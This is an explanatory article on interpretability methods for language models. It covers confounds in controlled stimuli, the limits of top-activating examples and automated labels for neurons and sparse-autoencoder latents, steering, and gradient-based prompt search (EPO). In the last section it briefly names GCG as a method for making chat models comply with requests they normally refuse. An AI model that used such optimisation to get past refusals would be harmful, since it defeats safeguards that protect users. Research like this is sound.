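# Controlled text stimuli for finding out what parts of a language model encode

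## Why a response to text is hard to interpret

Controlled text stimuli are texts that a researcher chooses or writes so that they differ in one known property, called the target variable, and match in as many others as possible. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have used such texts in experiments for decades. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now use them to find out what the parts of a language model respond to. A researcher gives the model two sets of texts, such as one with concrete words and one with abstract words, then records the activity of some internal part on each and compares the results. This comparison is easier to run than to interpret, because any two texts differ in many ways and the activity may depend on a difference that the researcher never considered.

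### Tokens, activations and units

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, while a rarer one may split into several. The language model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and then a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

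The numbers a model computes between its input and output are its activations. Qwen3-32B, one of the ten models in Tikhomirova and Wulff's *Where meaning lives* (2026), has 64 layers and a vector of 5,120 numbers at each position, so a single token produces about 330,000 numbers, not counting the neurons and heads inside the layers. Each step is simple arithmetic, as Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, but it is hard to explain why the steps together produce the model's behaviour.

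A unit is any part of the model whose response a researcher measures. The most obvious candidate is a single neuron, which yields one number per token. An attention head is another. A third is a direction, a weighted sum over many neurons, which makes sense if the network spreads one property across many neurons and gives each neuron a share in several properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a whole dictionary of directions from the first one's activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as

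x ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

where the d's are the directions in the dictionary and nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and its f is its activation.

Researchers have not settled which of these is the right thing to measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises treating the choice as a hypothesis, and notes that sparse autoencoders do not break a model's activity down in a unique way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that plain MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, which weakens one reason for preferring latents. The dispute matters less for the choice of stimuli, because whatever the unit, the researcher has to explain why its response is stronger on some texts than on others.

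### Encoding a property and using it

Suppose a unit is more active on plural nouns than on singular ones. The unit encodes grammatical number if its activation carries information about number, but showing that the model uses this information requires separate evidence that changing it changes the output.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a representation as encoding a property when the two have nonzero mutual information, meaning that knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property by any amount. This is a weaker claim than most researchers want to make. Mutual information depends on the sample of texts as well as on the unit, so if the concrete words in a sample are more frequent than the abstract ones, a unit that tracks only frequency will count as encoding concreteness.

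*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for questions about cause and effect. It counts a model's internal state as encoding the answer only if a linear readout recovers that answer and the same readout gives the opposite answer on a minimal pair, a second text that reverses the direction of causation and changes nothing else. The minimal pair excludes readouts that merely follow the wording. Sham and random readouts must also do no better than chance.

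Even a unit that passes such a test may have little influence on what the model does. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout could recover hierarchical relations from all four models tested, with accuracies from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions behind the readout often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Copying certain middle-layer activations from one image to another changed the predicted count, although a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) found little count information in them.

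Comparing responses to text therefore can't show that a model uses a property, which takes an intervention. But an intervention doesn't identify the property either. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If switching off a component changes the output, the component matters, but this doesn't show what it does. If a researcher mistakes a unit that responds to word frequency for one that responds to concreteness, switching it off may still change the output even though the label is wrong.

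### Text has no dial

Sensory physiologists can control their stimuli more easily than researchers who work with text. To learn what a cell in the visual system responds to, they can present a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, and rotate it by one degree without changing its contrast or stripe width. They can also raise the pitch of a tone without changing its loudness. Plotting the response against angle or pitch gives a tuning curve. Researchers have studied image models in a similar way, and *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes how they found neurons that respond cleanly to the orientation of a curve.

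Text is discrete, so there is no gradual way to change one word into another. Replacing *truth* with *spoon* in *She found the truth in the end* makes the object concrete, but it also changes other properties. The two words happen to have the same number of letters, but *spoon* is much rarer, and a tokeniser may split it differently. The likely continuation changes too, since a reader might expect *in the drawer* after *spoon*. Because activations at later positions depend on earlier tokens, the swap also affects the activations for the rest of the sentence. Using *house* instead would fix the frequency mismatch, but *house* can also be a verb.

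Researchers partly choose which activation represents a word. Tokens rarely line up with linguistically meaningful units (*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, 2026), so a researcher has to decide how to handle a word split into several tokens. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged over the tokens. They also had to choose a context, and tried each word alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, and in 50 sentences from a web corpus. Changing the context shifted the layers where word properties were easiest to read about as much as changing the model did.

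Some combinations of properties are missing from the language. *The English Lexicon Project* (Balota, Yap and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of *pint*, which breaks the spelling-to-sound rule that *hint* follows. How much this irregularity slows a reader depends on how common the word is, how many similarly spelled words share its pronunciation, how many contradict it, and how common all of those words are. An experimenter who wants to match irregular words to regular ones on all these properties can use only the irregular words that English already has.

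Lewis and Vladeanu (2006), in *What do we know about psycholinguistic effects?*, conclude that "frequency effects" are correlations, because experimenters can select words by their properties but can't manipulate those properties. Whatever causes people to say a word often, whether something about the word or about the world, may also produce the effect. A language model offers a way round this in principle, since one could retrain it on an edited corpus in which *spoon* is common. For a large model, that would take a lot of compute to test one word list.

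### Confounding in one formula

A confound is a property that varies together with the target variable and could explain the response instead. A simple linear model is enough to show how it works. Let T be the target variable, C the confound, and a the activation of the unit:

a = b1·T + b2·C + noise

The coefficients b1 and b2 give the unit's sensitivity to each. If a researcher averages over two lists of words and subtracts, and the noise averages out, what remains is

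difference in a = b1·(difference in T) + b2·(difference in C)

The researcher sees only the left-hand side, and wants b1.

Here is a case with invented numbers. T is concreteness, which people have rated on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two lists average 4.5 and 2.0, a difference of 2.5. C is Zipf frequency, a logarithmic scale on which one point is a factor of ten and 3 means about one occurrence per million words. The concrete list averages 4.5 and the abstract list 3.5. The unit is indifferent to concreteness, so b1 = 0, and its activation rises by 0.8 for each Zipf point, so b2 = 0.8. Then

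difference in a = 0 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8

and the unit appears to prefer concrete words. Statistics will not raise the alarm. With 50 words per list and a standard deviation of 1 within each list, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so the effect stands four standard errors from zero. With 5,000 words per list it stands forty away. More data shrinks the noise and leaves the confound exactly where it was.

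A confound can also hide a real effect. If another invented unit has b1 = 0.4 and b2 = −1.0, the difference between the same two lists is 0.4 × 2.5 − 1.0 × 1.0 = 0. The experiment would not detect this unit's response to concreteness.

A person's reaction time to the same word varies from one trial to the next, but a model with fixed weights gives essentially the same activation every time it processes the same text. For a language model, the noise term therefore consists almost entirely of properties of the texts that the formula leaves out. Each of them is a possible confound, and in a small sample some will differ between the lists by chance. Balota and colleagues put the usual size of a word-recognition experiment at 10 to 20 items per condition. If Zipf frequency has a standard deviation of 1, two random lists of 15 words will differ in mean frequency by more than a third of a point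 about one time in three.

A study of reading shows how a response can be misinterpreted when two features of the text vary together. Black and Byng (1986) reported that patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, read words with stress on the first syllable (*rampant*) better than words with stress on the second (*portray*). They concluded that stress guides how readers find a word in memory. In *Misplaced Stress on Prosody*, Cutler, Howard and Patterson (1989) pointed out that many more of the second-stress words began with a prefix, such as *con-* or *de-*, or with something resembling one, so stress varied with word structure. They drew up new lists of 35 words each, closely matched for frequency, length and how easily the words call up an image, and avoided words that split into two parts. The patient who had shown the largest stress effect in the original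 experiment now read 19 first-stress words and 21 second-stress words correctly. A second patient still read fewer second-stress words correctly (11, compared with 21 first-stress words), but he also dropped unstressed first syllables when naming pictures, so his difficulty was in speaking.

Researchers can measure a confound and subtract its effect by regression, but this works only as well as the confound is measured. Lewis and Vladeanu entered two published frequency counts into one regression on reaction times and found two "independent" frequency effects, presumably because each count captured part of the true frequency. Correcting for only one count would have left part of the frequency effect in the data. For a language model, the relevant count comes from its own training text, which most developers do not publish.

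Some controls don't detect this kind of error. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained probes to predict 58 word measures, including frequency and concreteness, and subtracted the score that the same probes reached on shuffled labels. Shuffling shows whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels. But it also destroys the correlation between concreteness and frequency, so the subtraction doesn't remove whatever frequency contributed to the concreteness score. They also found that frequency is easiest to read in earlier layers and concreteness in later ones, which is better evidence that the two are distinct inside the models.

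### Cutler's complaint

Real words have dozens of confounds, not just one like the formula. In *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, the psycholinguist Anne Cutler (1981) complained that progress in her field made experiments harder, because each newly discovered influence on word processing is one more variable that later experimenters have to control. She asked in the subtitle whether anyone would still be able to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990.

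Matching words on several properties quickly leaves few candidates. To use invented figures again, if a researcher starts with 10,000 words and each matching requirement rules out three quarters of the remaining candidates, five requirements leave about ten words. Real properties correlate, so some combinations are common while others have no examples. The missing combinations tend to be the ones needed to separate the target variable from its confounds.

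Experiments continued after 1990, which Lewis and Vladeanu attribute mainly to researchers choosing a few variables to control and ignoring the rest. They trace much of the field's disagreement to those choices. In one dispute over how quickly people name Japanese characters, an effect of the age at which people learn a word disappeared from the same data once the analysis included familiarity. Language models add more variables, such as the number of tokens in a word. They also remove some practical limits, since a model does not tire and can process a million sentences with no carryover from one to the next.

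### Three ways to get text

Researchers can take text from a corpus, search for it, or construct it, and each method handles the C term differently.

A corpus is a large collection of existing text. The most common way to use one is to read the passages that a unit responds to most strongly. Another is to run ordinary prose through the system and separate the variables in the analysis. *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (Abdou, 2022) describes a brain-imaging study of this kind, in which people read a chapter of Harry Potter and the researchers modelled visual, grammatical and discourse properties of the text together. Both methods use natural text, which keeps the correlations found in the language. Concrete words in a corpus, for example, differ from abstract ones in all the ways they do in the language, not just in concreteness.

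A search algorithm alters a prompt token by token to increase the unit's activation. It can do this by raising either b1·T or b2·C. But it can also find text that a corpus search misses. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a neuron for which corpus search found only horse racing, while the optimised text also contained words for motorbike racing.

A writer who constructs stimuli tries to make the difference in C zero from the start. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* with GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, using tasks from psycholinguistics such as the association between a name's sound and its gender. The method is slow, and it controls only the differences the writer thinks of. The writer's hunches can also bias the stimuli. Balota and colleagues cite evidence that word-recognition researchers can predict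 very well which of two closely matched words people will recognise faster, so they could bias a list without meaning to. In The American Scholar's *Tyler Is Setting Up a Tent*, Jess Love describes writing 24 parallel stories for a memory experiment as a graduate student. Every story had to open the same way and introduce three characters in the same places. One began with Tyler staking a flysheet, until Love wondered what undergraduates would know about flysheets and gave him a tent.

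## Reading the corpus examples that activate a unit most

The most common way to find out what a unit responds to uses existing text, so the researcher doesn't have to write stimuli. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records the unit's activation at every token, ranks the passages by their highest activation, and reads the first ten or twenty, which are called the unit's top-activating examples. If they are all about chess, the researcher labels the unit "chess".

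Reading the examples that activate a unit most needs no hypothesis in advance, which is its main advantage over constructed stimuli. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sparse autoencoder latent that fires on *freind*, *adress* and *recieve*. Someone studying word meaning with constructed stimuli would probably not have included misspellings, and so would have missed it.

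A dictionary of latents can have more than 260,000 entries, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a second language model read them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for latents. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model under study and picked 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. They marked the tokens on which the latent fired, listed how strongly it fired, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200. A language model then grades each label. In the simplest version, it receives the label and a mix of passages and must pick out those that activate the latent.

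The choice of corpus affects how many latents have any examples to read. In the larger of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, 15% of the latents never fired on the web sample, but only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the model's training data.

### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the first major warning about this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older Google model that turns a sentence into vectors instead of continuing it. The researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768-entry final-layer vector at a special token that stands for the whole input, and they called each entry a neuron.

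The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had an obvious theme in each corpus, but the themes were unrelated. In the Quora corpus, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash, Tears for Fears and others, so a researcher with only that corpus might have labelled the neuron "song titles". In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

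To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, with two people reading each set. They did not know how a program had chosen the sentences. Some sets held the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, and others held the ten that most activated a random direction, with arbitrary weights on the 768 entries. The rest held random sentences.

| Set of ten sentences | Number | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed | Sentences that fitted the pattern |
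|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The gap between 80% and 14% means that top-activating sentences do resemble one another and that the readers weren't inventing the patterns. But random directions yielded clear patterns as often as neurons did, so finding one is poor evidence that a unit is a meaningful part of the model. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The samples are small (five to eight neuron sets per corpus), and all come from the last layer of one model, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing.

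Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a direction in Quora therefore lie in a different region of the space from those furthest along it in the novels, and there is little reason to expect the two sets to be about the same thing.

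That explains why the patterns differ. The researchers think patterns appear at all because BERT places similar sentences near one another. If one question about song lyrics lies far along a direction, its neighbours probably do too, and they're also about song lyrics. The reader then attributes the neighbourhood's theme to the direction. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions in which readers had found a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). This fits the explanation, although both scores are tiny on a scale that runs to 1.

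The third cause is the readers. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

The same paper reports a more hopeful result from the whole range of activations. The researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal parts, and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from one part to the next. In a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, but far fewer would pass all four by chance. So some directions have a stable meaning, at least as far as word counts can show. The researchers expected such directions to be hard to recognise from the top ten sentences, because each sentence involves several concepts and the ten may share the wrong one.

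### What the top ten leave out

Picking extreme examples makes the correlations in corpus text look stronger. Suppose that a unit responds only to the confound C, not to the target variable T, and that in a corpus of 100,000 passages both properties are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The ten passages with the highest activation will average about 4 standard deviations above the mean on C and about 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 above the mean on T, which is higher than 99% of the corpus. A reader looking for T will find it in nearly every passage. A larger corpus doesn't help, because its ten most extreme passages lie even further above the mean on both properties.

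The dated sentences for neuron 221 have this problem even if one ignores the other corpora. They open with the word *On*, give a full date, report an event in the past tense and contain several proper names. Any of these properties, or a combination of them, could have produced the activation. To separate them, a researcher needs sentences that have some of the properties and lack others, such as a date in the middle of a sentence about the future. Wikipedia may contain such sentences, but they won't necessarily be among the ten with the highest activation.

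The top ten sentences are also a very small part of what a unit responds to. In the Quora corpus of 164,246 sentences, they make up 0.006%. A unit may fire strongly on something narrow and weakly on something broader. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that fires most strongly on the Titanic, and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period. The label "Titanic" fits the strong activations, but predictions of the weak ones based on it would often be wrong.

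Finally, a list of top-activating examples does not show where a unit fails to activate. A unit's top ten examples could all contain dates even if it did not activate on nine tenths of the sentences with dates. Sparse autoencoders are known to produce latents like this. Kim and colleagues describe "feature absorption", in which a latent appears to track a concept but fails to fire on arbitrary instances of it, where another latent fires instead.

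### Labelling from more of the range

The obvious remedy for the second problem is to show the labelling model weaker examples as well. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from top examples alone with labels written from examples across the whole range of activation. The labels from top examples were short and specific, and they were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the latent. Labels from the whole range covered more of the passages that activated it weakly, but were sometimes so broad that they hardly described anything. The researchers point out that grading would not reveal this difference if it also used only top examples, as much of the earlier grading largely did.

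Some of this comes from the latent rather than the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) grades latents without written labels, and finds that the most interpretable ones stay interpretable from their strongest activations down to their weakest. For the rest, accuracy drops more sharply as activations weaken. Choosing better examples can't produce a good short label for a latent whose weak activations have no clear pattern.

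Researchers now commonly mix the two kinds of example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A different model then tests the label on separate articles. The test includes random passages on which the latent does not fire, and harder passages on which it does not fire but another latent with a similar direction does. The harder passages partly address the missing failures. Random passages are too easy a comparison because they usually lack every property that the top examples share, so a label that names the wrong shared property will still tell the two groups apart.

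An accurate label can still fail to identify the unit. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two models, and found only 235 different labels. One of them, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents in 18 layers, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The experts sometimes recorded the differences in their notes, for instance that one plural-noun latent fired in algebra and another in scientific text. The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for dictionaries in general, since this collection concentrates on a few areas of grammar. Several layers may also carry the same property forward, in which case the same label is right for all of them. But the usual grading would not detect the difference between the algebra latent and the others. McCann suggests testing whether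 a label can separate passages that activate one latent from passages that activate its closest neighbour.

Language models now write and grade most labels, with little human checking. Kim and colleagues built a tool that directs people to the latents that most need their attention. Three language models label each latent independently, and the tool flags a latent for inspection when the labels or their scores disagree. A person then decides whether the fault lies in the label or in the latent. The label may have missed a shared surface form, such as a common suffix, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. Or the latent may activate on unrelated text that no label could describe. Three experts used the tool on a dictionary of 16,384 latents, sorting a small number by hand and training a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest.

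Labellers can agree on a wrong label, because they all read text with the same correlations and can all settle on the same confound. High scores can also be misleading. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that sparse autoencoders and several other methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found latents that did not respond to newly written text fitting their labels, even though those labels had scored above 0.9.

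### From a label to an effect

A label describes only the text on which a unit was active, but people often read it as a statement of what the unit does in the model. These can differ because a language model predicts the next token, and some units are better described by what comes next than by what came before. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to follow, and the passages before those points have no simple property in common.

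*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word *John*. It does this both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem to mix two unrelated subjects, but its effect on the output is the same for both. The automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

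Researchers often check a latent's label by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. If steering a latent labelled "cooking" makes the model write about cooking, they accept the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering at one strength is not enough. They varied the strength, and in some experiments steered several latents together or used random directions of matched size.

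Their clearest case is a latent in Gemma 2 2B. Its top-activating examples were passages in which the model disclaims having feelings or opinions because it is an AI, often with a comparison to humans. The researchers asked the model questions such as what topic fascinates it. Without steering, 35 of 36 answers contained a disclaimer and 2 used a collective "we". When the researchers subtracted a moderate multiple of the direction, 22 answers contained a disclaimer and all 36 used "we", while the text remained as varied and fluent as before. No one would have expected the "we" from the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an "activation regime", the behaviour that accompanies the latent's usual activations, rather than how steering along the direction changes the output.

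The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Steering with a similar latent in Qwen3 1.7B moved the answers from disclaimers to a contemplative, philosophical voice, but only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength avoided repetitive text. The researchers then screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen latents with a rule they had fixed beforehand, and found no further switch that left the text coherent. Even in the Gemma case, at least 22 answers had both the disclaimer and the "we", so the new voice often appeared alongside the old one instead of replacing it. Also, a latent's activation is never negative, so subtracting more of its direction than was present puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce through that latent. The result is a good reason not to use a label to predict the effects of steering, but it is weaker evidence that the label misdescribes the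 text that activates the latent.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute from the model's weights which output tokens each latent makes more likely, without reading any examples. For about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models, these tokens formed a coherent group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off one of these latents changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparison latent did. The method gives no simple description of the remaining latents, so it can't replace reading text.

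### How many jobs a neuron has

People distrusted top-activating examples in large part because they believed a typical neuron has several unrelated functions, which no short label could describe correctly. This belief seemed well supported in 2023. Cammarata recalls that an automated labelling project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that the belief was mostly mistaken. In current models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The two signs, or "neuron poles", often go with different kinds of text, so a researcher who reads them together may miss two clear patterns. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls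 these estimates preliminary and says they depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata also co-wrote, reports more direct measurements on a larger Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. Strong activations also mattered most. Zeroing the weakest 92% of the neuron activations tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This partly answers the complaint that top examples hide the middle of the range, because activations there may have little effect. Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons describe a model as sparsely as latents do is consistent with these results.

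How little the middle does seems to depend on the model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, compared with about 8% in the Goodfire test. That is about 286,000 neurons, twenty times as many as the smallest Gemma 3 needed. These figures measure how many neurons matter at once, not whether each has a single function. A labelling study to test the 90% estimate is still to come.

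Even when strong activations account for most of a unit's influence, the top ten examples are a tiny sample of them. Tigges and colleagues place most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a corpus of ten billion tokens, like the one they used, each of those tails contains 300 million tokens. The top ten are also not the strongest activations possible, since text written from descriptions of the neurons produced higher activations than anything in that corpus. AI agents wrote those descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. The descriptions could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy.

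Shone and Dunlap judged each neuron by what it contributes to the output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. But it doesn't show that top examples reveal what a neuron does, since the *John* neuron has one function and a description based on its inputs still left that function out.

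The BERT result and the 2026 results also concern different units. Bolukbasi and colleagues' "neurons" were entries in BERT's final-layer output vector, whereas the recent work studies neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear step, which is a reason to expect the model to use it for something in particular. There is less reason to expect this of an entry in the output vector, which may be why such entries did no better than random directions. Both findings could well be right. Even if a neuron has only one role, a researcher who reads its top examples still has to work out which of their shared properties that role involves.

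Researchers can use top examples to shortlist units and then look for other evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons for safety work by combining top-activating passages, automated descriptions and a readout of the words each neuron promotes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

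## Searching for activating text by gradient

A researcher can build new text that activates a unit as strongly as possible, instead of ranking existing passages. The method comes from research on image models. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), start with an image of random noise and compute the gradient, which gives how much a slight increase in each pixel's value would change the unit's activation. They adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat both steps many times. With some constraints to suppress noise, the result is often a recognisable picture, such as a patch of fur or a ball.

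### Why the image method fails on text

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words *green* and *red*. A program can instead adjust a token's embedding, the vector that a language model uses for that token, because embeddings can change gradually. However, the adjusted vector usually doesn't belong to any token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls such a vector a "soft token". *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* reports an attempt to replace each optimised vector with the nearest real word. The average cosine similarity between the vectors and their nearest words was only 0.24 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and the words activated the neurons less than text from a corpus did.

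In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised one vector for each of 924 neurons in BERT, then tried every word in the vocabulary to find the one that activated the same neuron most. The vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best words. But the vectors did not resemble words. The cosine similarity between a vector and its closest word averaged 0.12, less than the similarity between *sofa* and *unit* (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

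Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, since words produce only about 3% of the activation that an optimised input vector can. This conclusion seems too strong. BERT never receives such vectors when it processes text, so a neuron's response to them is weak evidence of how it responds to text. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, which push a network to extreme responses without resembling anything it normally processes. They also optimised one word at a time, so they could not have detected a neuron that responds to a phrase. The method worked better for groups of neurons. When they optimised a vector for 250 neurons that a particular word activated strongly, that word was the closest one to the result in 67% of cases.

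Another method, called Gumbel-softmax, starts with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary at each position in the text. The program adjusts the weights by gradient while lowering a "temperature", which concentrates the weight on fewer and fewer words until one remains. In a small network trained on image captions, this method produced the motorbike words for the racing neuron that corpus search had linked only to horses, but it was unreliable in BERT.

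Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, but the program often failed to reach the starting activation again. They then made the problem easier by letting the program change only one word. In one such run, *hands* would have activated the neuron most, but it had little weight in the mixture. The program discarded it and ended up choosing among three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to *for*, but not to any of the words with similar embeddings. A gradient is little help with a neuron like that, because moving towards *for* may not raise the activation until the vector is very close to it.

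### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) avoids mixtures. Its method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), tests only real tokens and uses the gradient to choose which ones to try. EPO extends greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse.

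GCG maximises a single score, and the text it produces is usually gibberish. EPO subtracts a penalty for improbable text:

score = activation − λ × cross-entropy

The cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts the prompt. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability). Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B, an open model whose cross-entropy averages 3.7 on twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large text collection. This is equivalent to guessing among about 40 equally likely tokens each time. The standard deviation is 1.1, so they treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as ordinary text.

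The weight λ determines how much the program favors natural text over high activation. For a neuron in Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues found the prompt *Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example*, with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and the less natural *Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example*, with an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. At λ = 0.1 their scores are 6.99 and 9.36, so the less natural prompt ranks higher. The order reverses at λ = 1, where the scores are 3.86 and 2.45. Since the most informative λ varies from unit to unit, EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10.

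To compute a gradient for tokens, the program writes each one as a one-hot vector. This is a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the token's own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying the list by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the model's output doesn't change. But the program can now calculate how the score would change if any of the zeros rose slightly. If g(v) is the gradient for token v at some position, then

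change in score from replacing u with v ≈ g(v) − g(u)

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token at every position, or about 600,000 possible replacements for a twelve-token prompt. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a replacement changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. EPO therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements.

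A run begins with eight prompts of twelve random tokens and lasts 300 rounds. In each round, the program:

1. computes the gradient for each prompt and lists the 512 most promising tokens at each position;
2. makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's list;
3. runs the model on all 256 variants to measure their actual activation and cross-entropy;
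4. keeps the variant with the highest score for each of the eight values of λ.

One variant can score best for several values of λ and fill several places. The final prompts range from fluent ones with modest activation to strange ones with high activation, and the researcher can choose among them.

Because EPO changes one token at a time, it can get stuck on a prompt that no single change improves, even if changing two tokens together would. This is a particular problem for words that span two tokens. The program therefore restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a λ at random between 0.67 and 6, keeps only the best prompt for that λ, and rebuilds the set of prompts from it. The results are worse at first, but within ten rounds they are typically better than before the restart.

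An EPO run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card, which is far less computation than processing a large corpus to study a single neuron. However, one pass through a corpus covers every unit in the model, whereas EPO needs a separate run for each, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about 38 days on the same card.

### The "example" neuron

The two prompts above are for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, or L10.N5, which Thompson and colleagues studied in most detail. They ran EPO 60 times from different random starts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed the neuron's strongest triggers. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6.

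| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
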